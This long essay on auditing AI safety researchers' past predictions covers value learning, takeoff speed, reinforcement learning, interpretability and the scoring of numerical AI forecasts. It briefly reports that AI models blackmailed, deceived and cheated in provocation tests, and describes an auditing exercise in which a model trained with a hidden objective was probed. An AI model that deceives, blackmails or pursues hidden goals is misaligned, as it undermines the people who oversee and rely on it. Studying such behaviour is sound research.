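In an invented example, an optimist would have given a 90 percent chance that chatbots would understand what people mean by an ordinary request, and a pessimist 45 percent. A reader who considered both views equally likely before seeing such chatbots should now consider the optimist's twice as likely as the pessimist's. But if an old text shows that the pessimist also expected this with 90 percent confidence, seeing the chatbots gives the reader no reason to favor either view.

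Much of the argument among alignment researchers is about whether AI's good behaviour today is evidence against pessimism. Some pessimists say it isn't, because they always expected AI to look good until it became dangerous. Critics reply that a person who would have accepted any behaviour before the disaster made no prediction, and should lose credibility relative to someone who predicted what happened. The critics are right when a pessimist's argument relies on a general account of how training works, because that account should apply to today's models too. Their reply is weaker against an argument about what a system will do once it can escape human control.

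### Would machines struggle to learn human values?

The best-known text here is Yudkowsky's 2007 parable, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. It imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which brings about whatever outcome its owner specifies. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, so he asks for her to be as far as possible from its centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each new condition still leaves something out, because the owner cares about far more than he can list. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

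Sixteen years later, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models, the programs behind chatbots, counted against this way of thinking. He pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4 usually did what users meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, so people could ask it whether an outcome was good and get a judgement about as reliable as an ordinary person's. He argued that MIRI's researchers had expected even this to be hard. In 2016, for example, Nate Soares of MIRI had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the next year, Soares said the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which floods a room because Mickey Mouse told it to fill a cauldron, was a fairly realistic picture of AI.

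The MIRI researchers replied that they had worried about what an AI system would care about, and had never doubted that it could understand people. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the parable, saying that its point was the complexity of what people would have to make a superintelligence want. Older texts support him. Soares warned in the abstract of his 2016 paper that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions might still not act on them. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes at length, compared such a machine to people who know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraception anyway.

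Soares also argued that the hard part is naming a goal that stays good when a very powerful system pursues it to the limit, not answering everyday dilemmas. Another sceptic remarked that a program could always have phoned a random person and asked what is good, and that nobody would call this progress on alignment. A defender of Barnett's argument replied that a stranger on the phone knows nothing about the decision and is too slow to consult every time, whereas a language model can be part of the system that decides.

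Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, did concede one error, writing that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. Barnett found a 2010 exchange that shows what they had expected instead. Someone had written that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied that he would try to remember the line. If AI had learned to understand English only shortly before it could control Earth's destiny, researchers would have had almost no time to use its grasp of human values to make it safe, rather than the years they have had.

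An auditor should therefore split this expectation into three claims. The claim that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values should be dropped, because neither side attributes it to MIRI. The claim that people could not get usable judgements about values from a machine until it was too late was mostly wrong. Whether a very capable system will act on human values is still open. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, some researchers now think models absorb human values from the text they learn from, while others point out that nobody has tested this on systems much more capable than people.

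Barnett's experience also shows why someone neutral should write the wording. He stated several times that he was not accusing MIRI of thinking AI would fail to understand people, but the first replies attacked him for making that accusation. A later reviewer judged that the discussion had "essentially failed to make progress". The discussion went best when a bystander restated each side's position in a sentence or two, and Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate.

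He also asked Soares to name something that models would still be unable to do by 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. Soares did not expect the next models to come up with the indirect answers that alignment researchers later proposed, such as having the AI work out what people would want if they knew more. He thought the test was only loosely related to the dispute, but an auditor can check the prediction.

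### Would takeoff be sudden?

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated its speed online with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky thought an AI system able to improve its own design might go from modest ability to overwhelming power in weeks or hours, so one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to come from many organisations building on one another's work, so none would get far ahead.

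Ten years later, Christiano took up the gradual side in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI system would already transform the world. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he wrote that "lots of people in the AI safety community" strongly disagreed.

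The two sides defined takeoff speed differently. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research group, compares this with Christiano's definition, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A three-year takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition but could be slow or fast by Christiano's. Yudkowsky (2021) also objected to Christiano's remark that slow takeoff means faster progress. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to arrive further from today, even if they expect them earlier relative to the arrival of superintelligence.

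Christiano's test has not produced a result. World output grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in a little over 23 years. A four-year doubling needs growth of about 19 percent a year, and a one-year doubling needs 100 percent.

The other evidence mostly favours the gradual side. Several companies have released a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last, and no small, obscure project has raced ahead of them. Researchers have been able to correct mistakes between versions. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work on AI safety at FAR.AI and Redwood Research, told Transformer that a new model will not give its owner a decisive advantage, because it costs so much to build, improves slowly during training and follows a very smooth trend.

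But smooth progress can also be quick. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. Tom Davidson had estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and at most another year to become far superhuman. If that happens soon, the world economy may not have time for a four-year doubling first, so Christiano's test would classify the takeoff as fast even though AI had improved smoothly. Other critics object to measuring takeoff by output at all, because people could lose control of AI before growth speeds up.

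Christiano lost the olympiad bet. He had put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at 8 percent and Yudkowsky at more than 16 percent, and AI systems reached the gold standard that summer. By the formula above, an undecided reader should now give odds of about two to one in favour of whatever view of AI progress led Yudkowsky to the higher figure. This is a modest shift, and faster progress in mathematics is not the same as a sudden takeoff.

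Many experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* still expected a fast takeoff. Four thought a takeoff lasting months, days or hours was likely, and one thought it unlikely. Three of them reasoned that progress would change once AI could do AI research. So far, Yudkowsky has been wrong about how AI would approach human level, and Hanson and Christiano have been closer. What happens after AI reaches that level is still undecided, and this was always the more important half of the claim.

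### Would advanced AI come from reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned it. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly in this way and beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Daniel Filan recalled in *Big Picture AI Safety* that many people at the time thought the first generally intelligent system would look like AlphaGo. Another interviewee, Jamie Bernardi, said the field originally pictured an agent that would reason its way to general intelligence from first principles, and that things were not turning out that way.

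Both spoke after ChatGPT's release, so their accounts are weak evidence of what people thought in 2016. Researchers' admissions about their own views are better evidence. By 2024 Christiano had acknowledged that he was wrong in 2018 and 2019 to expect reinforcement learning to use most of the computing power in advanced systems. Shah had doubted that ordinary deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would ever lead to general AI, and later called this clearly wrong. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, shook him in June 2018 because its methods were so simple.

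Christiano also looked up forecasts he had written down in autumn 2018. He had given about a 15 percent chance that, by 2028, short tasks and human feedback would be enough to train models with transformative abilities. He thought this figure, though low, was higher than almost anyone else in machine learning would have given. Saying only that he had expected the wrong kind of AI would have left out this information.

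The verdict shifted again after companies began releasing reasoning models in late 2024. They train these models with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. A reader asked Christiano whether he had been less wrong than he had thought a year earlier.

There is a good case that he had. Reward-based training now supplies abilities that text prediction alone did not, and Christiano had repeatedly warned that it might matter more in future. On the other reading, the original picture is still wrong because developers apply the rewards to a model that has already learned human concepts from text. The difference matters for safety. Bernardi suggested that a system that begins to seek power may have picked up the habit from human writing rather than worked out that power is useful.

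So far, it appears that researchers were wrong about where general AI systems would start, though they may still be right about what makes them most capable. Filan has warned against replacing one overconfident expectation with another, since people may now be as attached to language models as they once were to AlphaGo. In the same interviews, seven people expected the first human-level AI to resemble current language models and four did not. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* reports that Yudkowsky also doubted that text prediction with a little reinforcement learning would scale that far.

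This mistake also helps explain the one about values. A system that learns by playing millions of games against itself has no obvious way to learn what people care about, as Transformer notes, whereas a system that learns from human writing does. An auditor who counts the two mistakes as independent will make the field look worse than it was, because anyone who assumed the wrong kind of AI was likely to make both.

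### Would researchers reverse-engineer whole networks?

A neural network is a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted, and its developers cannot tell how it works just by reading them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the algorithms a network has learned. Neel Nanda did this for a small network that performed clock arithmetic, in which nine plus five makes two. He found that it represented each number as an angle and combined the angles. Researchers hoped eventually to explain a large language model just as completely.

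Bensinger defended that ambition by arguing that nobody could yet study an AI system's methods and then build a better algorithm by hand, so researchers must still lack some level of understanding. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a more practical reason in *Big Picture AI Safety*. He thought only interpretability could completely rule out that a model was deceiving people, because tests of its behaviour could never settle the question. Ajeya Cotra, another interviewee, preferred outside tests. She thought they might provide 85 percent of what was needed, while interpretability had no traction or even a good definition of success.

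In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Nanda, stopped treating complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and turned to the more modest one of partial understanding that helps with particular safety problems. One long-standing sceptic called the outcome entirely foreseeable and said he had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems for that reason. The omission predates the team's change of goal, but omitting a topic is not the same as predicting that it will fail.

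The modest version has had some success. In one exercise, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only question the model, and failed. But one of the successful teams was not allowed to use the main interpretability tool and found the answer by searching the training data.

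Researchers have not achieved full reverse-engineering, and one leading team no longer expects to soon, but the evidence does not yet show a collective forecasting failure. Some of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* described interpretability as a speculative bet with a large payoff, and a researcher can reasonably work on something that will probably fail. To show a forecasting error, an auditor would need old texts in which people called full reverse-engineering likely or built plans that depended on it.

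### What the field got right

An audit that lists only mistakes will mislead its readers as badly as one that lists only successes. Some of the evidence for the successes comes from a former critic, the journalist Dylan Matthews. In 2015 he attended a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources people give, and was dismayed to hear so much about AI. He warned in Vox that speculation was distracting the movement from poverty and animal welfare. Eleven years later he conceded that he had been plainly wrong and that the people worried about AI had often been right.

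Matthews's argument depends on what they could have known in the summer of 2015, when OpenAI did not exist and nobody had invented the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They still expected AI to improve quickly and change society. Matthews had assumed that if they were right, leading computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing too. Those groups turned out to be worse at prediction than he had thought.

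The broad expectation that AI would become powerful was clearly right, and most experts had disagreed with it. But Matthews mainly cites people he met who later became prominent, much as Bezemer began with economists who had been right. He does mention the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists with a poor record. Being right about AI's power is also little evidence of being right about how hard alignment is. Someone can correctly predict that AI will become powerful but be wrong about what will make it dangerous, just as economists could be right about the housing bubble but wrong about how the crisis would spread.

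Christiano got some narrower predictions right. He wrote in 2015 that agents built from language models would work well. In 2016 he suggested that the first sign of serious trouble would be people finding inputs that make a system misbehave. He also says he expected that, long before AI was dangerous, it would become good at predicting which actions people would approve of. He invited readers to look for posts that contradict him, because he assumed his reading of them was biased.

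### Memories that improve with time

Few researchers issue that invitation. One participant in the discussions of 2019 wrote that people had since forgotten or dismissed assumptions that were common then, and had sometimes deliberately played them down to make the field's record look better. His evidence was a 2019 post by Shah and a co-author about household robots. They explained that a robot told to clean a room may break a vase because its designers forgot to say that they wanted the vase intact. He thought that if a robot cleaned well and broke nothing, many researchers would say they had never considered avoiding such damage a hard problem, although the post presented it as one and tried to solve it.

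The archive only partly supports him. In 2018 another researcher commented that a similar proposal might help with housecleaning robots and still fail for superintelligence. He worried that such research could make matters worse if people relied on it. At least one person, then, said at the time what others now say they always thought. The participant replied that the researcher had asked only for solutions that would keep working as AI improved, which is a weaker claim than calling the robot problem easy. Shah described how his own views had changed. When he joined the field in late 2017, he thought the task was to write down the right goal for an AI system. By mid-2019 he was less worried about getting such a goal slightly wrong.

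His account shows how both sides can be sincere. A researcher who changed his mind in 2019 may now believe he always held the later view, and hindsight bias makes this easier once events have supported it. A critic who was new to the field in 2019 may have mistaken an introductory example for the main problem, and may now accuse more experienced colleagues of revising a view they never held.

A reviewer of Barnett's post offered the good rule that somebody who read Yudkowsky's essays in 2024 knows their contents better than somebody who read them in 2008 and relies on memory. The reviewer applied this rule even to Yudkowsky, preferring his own reading of the parable to Yudkowsky's later explanation. This is right for establishing what readers could have learned from the essay, but it goes too far for establishing what Yudkowsky believed, because he may have expressed his meaning badly. An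 auditor who wants to know what a whole field expected needs to know both.

Auditors can also measure how badly researchers misremember their expectations. Before opening the archive, they could ask researchers to write down what they remember expecting in, say, 2019, and how confident they were. They could then compare each answer with what that person published in 2019. If the errors mostly make researchers' past views look better than they were, the auditors will know roughly how far to discount memories for which no text survives.

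### Why a verdict can reverse

The verdict on reinforcement learning changed within about a year because researchers had conceded the point while the technology was still developing. The other verdicts could change too. Transformer reports that AI models have blackmailed, deceived and cheated in tests designed to provoke misconduct. These results support the old worry that a system can understand what people want and do something else, but they do not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

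Each verdict should therefore carry a date and a note of what would reopen it. Suitable observations might be these:

| Expectation | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will not reliably act on human values | Models that describe those values well but abandon them once their work is too advanced for people to check | Models that keep acting on them under the same conditions |
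| Takeoff will be sudden | One project that goes from human level to far beyond it within months, leaving the others behind | Several years in which rival systems pass human level at a similar pace |
| Reinforcement learning will produce the most advanced AI | Abilities on long tasks that come mostly from rewards | Similar abilities in models that developers trained almost entirely on text |
| Researchers will reverse-engineer whole networks | A handwritten program that reproduces much of what a large model does | Explanations that keep working for small networks and keep failing for large ones |

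Both sides should approve the entries before anyone collects the evidence. Someone who rejects every proposed observation in the last column may still be right, but an auditor should record that view as untestable with present evidence and not count it as a success when nothing contradicts it.

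## Scoring numerical forecasts of AI progress

When a forecast gives a probability and a date, auditors can avoid most arguments over its wording. Several groups have collected such forecasts about AI since 2021, and enough of the dates have passed for researchers to score them. Most of these forecasts concern what AI systems can do, because forecasts of danger are much harder to check.

### Calibration and the Brier score

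Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Nobody can judge this from a single forecast, since an event with a probability of 21 percent should still happen about one time in five. The Brier score gives each forecast a mark of its own:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

The Brier score of a forecast is $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything always scores 0.25. In 2022 a group of experts gave a probability of 21.4 percent to a result that AI later achieved on MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems. Their score is $(0.214 - 1)^2$, or about 0.62, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent.

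Forecasters can expect a worse score if they exaggerate. Someone who believes an event is 70 percent likely and says so can expect a score of 0.21. If she says 100 percent to sound confident, she can expect 0.30, because three times in ten she will get the worst possible score.

Well-calibrated forecasts can still be useless. Suppose three events out of ten happen. A forecaster who gives each of the ten a 30 percent chance is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21. Another forecaster gives 60 percent to five events, including the three that happen, and 0 percent to the rest. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his average is 0.12, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. He scored better because he partly distinguished the events that would happen from those that would not, a skill statisticians call resolution.

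### The tournament of 2022

The experts were taking part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts or superforecasters, people with outstanding records in ordinary forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces the idea of superforecasters to a US government-sponsored tournament of 2011–15, in which researchers found that keeping score could identify people who forecast much better than average.

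The 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of them had an answer, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored those. The probabilities below come from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, and the Brier scores are calculated from them.

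| What AI achieved | Experts | Brier score | Superforecasters | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 21.4% | 0.62 | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| MMLU result (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 0.56 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
| QuALITY result (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 0.64 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Average | 24.6% | 0.58 | 9.7% | 0.82 |

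The comparison with 0.25 is slightly unfair. People forecast a benchmark score, and if an auditor later scores the probability they gave to a result at least as high as the actual one, the event being scored has always happened. Even perfectly calibrated forecasters would average about 0.33 on such questions, because their probabilities would be spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. The experts did clearly worse than that, and the superforecasters far worse.

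Better language models lay behind all four results, so anyone who underestimated that trend was likely to miss every time. If the four results were independent, the experts' own probabilities would make the combination a one-in-500 event, and the superforecasters' would make it about one in 32,000. If the four could only happen together, the combination would be as likely as the least likely of them, which is 8.6 percent for experts and 2.3 percent for superforecasters. The actual probability is somewhere between these extremes, which for the experts could mean anything from near-certain proof of a fault to fairly ordinary bad luck.

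Older evidence makes bad luck a less plausible explanation. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* reports that the first results were far above what most forecasters had expected, and Steinhardt admits underestimating progress too. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low. Errors in the same direction year after year suggest a fault in the forecasting, as they did with the Bank of England's wage forecasts.

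Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over the 38 questions, which is surprising given the table. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. One reason may be that experts were more optimistic about technology generally, which would have helped them on AI but hurt them on climate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, but experts did so by more.

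Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. Those rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that never happened. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat the trend rule. An auditor should therefore test these rules on the same questions before crediting anyone with insight.

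The date of each forecast also matters. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus a similar question. Their final forecast was 95 percent, and the best score by 1 January 2025 was 94.8 percent. But they could update their forecast until the day the question closed, when the answer was already public. Only their forecasts from 2021 or 2022 would be comparable with the tournament's.

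### A survey that came close

Some forecasters did much better. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes explainers on AI, asked its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the answers of 421 people. Most who had worked on AI had done so for five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

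| Question | Known when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | 80 percent ranges that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
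| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73.0% |

The last column measures calibration. People could add a range that they were 80 percent sure would contain the answer, so about 80 percent of the ranges should have contained it. Across these six questions the average is 75 percent, which is good. But the 111 people who gave a range for revenue were all tested against the same number. If one lab had signed a few large contracts late, the figure for the whole group could have changed.

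The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly due to luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2 percent to about 25 percent. The median forecast was around 30 percent below the final result before the announcement and around 10 percent above it afterwards. The overall forecast of 40 percent combined responses from both periods. OpenAI measured the 25 percent score itself, but Epoch AI, whose tests decided the outcome, never measured o3 above about 19 percent.

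On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI concluded from people's stated reasons that some had not extended the existing trend and others had expected AI companies not to report high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Part of the error on revenue came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was months old; the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Even from the true figure, the two- to threefold growth that many people assumed would have produced at most $19 billion.

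### Eighteen months, group by group

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from a wider range of people against what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public expected far too little progress. For example, superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

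AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, by a wide margin in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a great open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86 if the solution holds.

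Todd made most of his formal forecasts on a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. This was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but AI reached 94 percent by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23 percent by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. The median forecast can hide higher ones. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60 percent on the benchmark's hard problems by 2030.

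Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he placed his forecasts about halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also thought about benchmarks in percentage points. A score that doubles at a steady rate takes as long to go from 2 percent to 4, which looks negligible, as it does to go from 10 percent to 20.

Company leaders were the only group that tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. By Todd's rule of thumb, what they promised in six months arrived in six to 18. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025 in which AI soon takes over AI research, also predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, later raised to about 75 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own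 work, but their result was less favorable to them than Todd's estimate of 70 to 90 percent. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It expected the leading company to earn at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

This ranking is less certain than the individual misses. When progress speeds up, people who always predict fast progress will look skilled, just as people who predict disaster every year looked skilled in 2008. Company leaders may have known more than outsiders, but they also had an incentive to impress investors. An auditor would need their forecasts from slower years to tell whether they knew more or would have predicted fast progress anyway. Todd also chose the range of six to 18 months after seeing the results. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have little visible effect on total output and employment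 by now, so they did not underestimate everything.

### How the biological anchors estimate worked

An auditor can use a score to measure how wrong a forecast was, but needs the forecast's written reasoning to find out why. The AI forecast with the best-documented reasoning is Ajeya Cotra's. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that probably controlled most of the money in AI safety, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, asked her when human-level AI would arrive. She estimated a date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

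She assumed that developers would get there by training ever larger neural networks, so the date depended on when they could afford enough computation. Her model had four main inputs.

- **Computation needed.** Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations. Nobody knew how many a transformative system would take, so Cotra used comparisons with biology, the "anchors". Some started from the computing power of a human brain and varied how far ahead the system had to plan, from seconds to years. Another counted all the computation that animals' nervous systems had performed during evolution. She weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them.
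- **Spending.** She estimated how much companies would pay for a single training run.
- **Hardware prices.** She projected how much computation a dollar would buy.
- **Algorithmic progress.** Researchers find ways to get the same performance from less computation, which has the same effect as buying more.

The last three combine into growth in "effective" computation. If that growth is steady, the waiting time is

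$$\text{years} = \frac{\log_{10}(\text{needed}) - \log_{10}(\text{available})}{\log_{10}(\text{yearly growth factor})}$$

The top line is the gap in powers of ten. A gap of ten powers of ten closes in 20 years if effective computation grows about 3.2-fold a year (half a power of ten), and in 10 years if it grows tenfold a year. Cotra's calculation was more elaborate, partly because she expected spending growth to slow later, and her median date was in the early 2050s.

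Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was unsound. He distrusted the anchors, and he expected the decisive advance to be a new method that no efficiency trend could capture. A steady fall in the cost of flight, for example, would not explain why people could build aeroplanes in 1920 but not in 1900. He also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people looking for better ones would probably find them before then.

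### Which input was wrong

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which Scott Alexander published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, compared Cotra's inputs with what had happened since. It drew on a 2025 review by John Crox, which used Epoch AI's measurements to assess a later version of the model. Cotra had been close on spending and hardware prices, although few people in 2020 expected companies to build such large data centres. She had not accounted for companies also training each model for longer. Her large error was to assume that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, when their efficiency tripled each year.

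The table shows how much each error matters for a gap of ten orders of magnitude. Cotra's figures imply that computation grew about 2.8-fold a year, not counting gains from algorithms.

| Inputs | Raw computation | Algorithms | Together | Powers of ten a year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 0.56 | 18 |
| Only raw computation corrected | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 0.67 | 15 |
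| Only algorithms corrected | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.3× | 0.92 | 11 |
| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 1.03 | 10 |

Readers in 2020 mostly argued about the anchors, which looked strange but mattered less. If Cotra had overstated the computation needed by a factor of 1,000, correcting the error would bring her forecast forward by about five years at the rate of growth she assumed. Alexander adds that the extreme anchors roughly cancelled out, so keeping only the most plausible one hardly changes the answer.

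Cotra had taken the rate for algorithms mainly from one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow task with a clear score than they would on something as broad as transformative AI. The argument was sensible, but she should have assumed faster progress, because later research showed that progress is much slower on tasks that have become easy, as AlexNet's had, than on those at the limit of what AI can do. Even without her adjustment, the study's trend is only about a 1.7-fold improvement a year, which would have closed the gap in 15 years.

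Cotra had acknowledged this weakness, writing that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed this and warned that the elaborate model might depend on one or two rough guesses. He was mainly worried about another input, the falling price of hardware, but his general point was right. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the safety group Apollo Research, objected that the model used single numbers instead of ranges for key growth rates. This is partly why the model gave less than a 10 percent chance to a date as early as the one many forecasters now expect.

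In a comment on Alexander's retrospective, David Schneider-Joseph raised another doubt, which Alexander passed on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had judged that AI algorithms were around 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys. Schneider-Joseph observed that the same comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. But if algorithms triple in efficiency every year, they improve more than a billionfold in 20 years, so the comparisons are weak evidence of how efficient algorithms were in 2020.

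Some people think correcting one number would not have changed Cotra's forecast. In a discussion of Alexander's post, *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a critic suggested that she might have unconsciously adjusted other inputs until the date sounded reasonable. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, in the direction opinion was already moving, and said the change came mostly from more thought and conversation. Alexander answered that she had only one study of algorithms to work from and that most of her other inputs had proved accurate. The critic replied that her 2022 revision contained several other changes that shortened the forecast, so she could have reached an earlier date by adjusting other inputs. Saved drafts of the model would help settle this by showing whether she changed inputs after seeing the date they produced.

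Alexander's verdict on Yudkowsky is mixed. No new method of the kind Yudkowsky described had appeared by early 2026, and progress had stayed smooth enough to measure. But judging by current opinion, Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date than Cotra did. Alexander thinks the reasoning models of 2024 were too small a change to count as the new method. Someone could argue that they do count, and the disagreement is hard to settle because nobody defined a new method in advance.

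The date itself has not been tested either. Alexander compared Cotra's median with the dates informed people now expect, which range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, but those people could be wrong too. When Crox put the measured growth rates into the later version of the model, it gave 2030. So far the evidence has refuted one input, and that makes the 2050s look late only if the rest of the model is roughly right.

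### From capabilities to danger

Forecasters' track records on AI progress have not yet shown whose fears to take seriously, though many people want them for that purpose. In the tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with views on the main long-term risks. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as people who expected them later.

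Two people can make the same forecast of AI progress and still disagree about the danger, because a forecast of danger also depends on what the AI does once it exists. Suppose both give a 90 percent chance that AI will outperform human scientists by 2035. If it does, they will both score 0.01. One thinks such AI has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the other thinks 40 percent, so their overall estimates of catastrophe are 1.8 and 36 percent. Their scores don't show which estimate is better, because they disagree only about what happens after AI outperforms human scientists.

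Benchmarks also don't directly measure the risks people fear. The tasks in RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves huge bodies of code and many jobs at once, so a model could match experts on RE-Bench and still be unable to run a research programme. AI Digest asked about risk more directly, using the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its models. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that the level would rise for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rose, for an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50 percent each time. But these levels are still a company's judgement of its own products, and OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before forecasts about it could be scored.

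A good record on ordinary questions may not transfer to unusual or high-stakes ones either. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that forecasts on about a million questions generally matched how often the events happened, but were biased in some of the areas with the largest consequences. AI systems now forecast as well as the best people or better, though only a year earlier Lu's *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found them well behind experts. But Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) says nobody yet knows how far their skill declines on less usual questions, such as what would follow if another event happened first.

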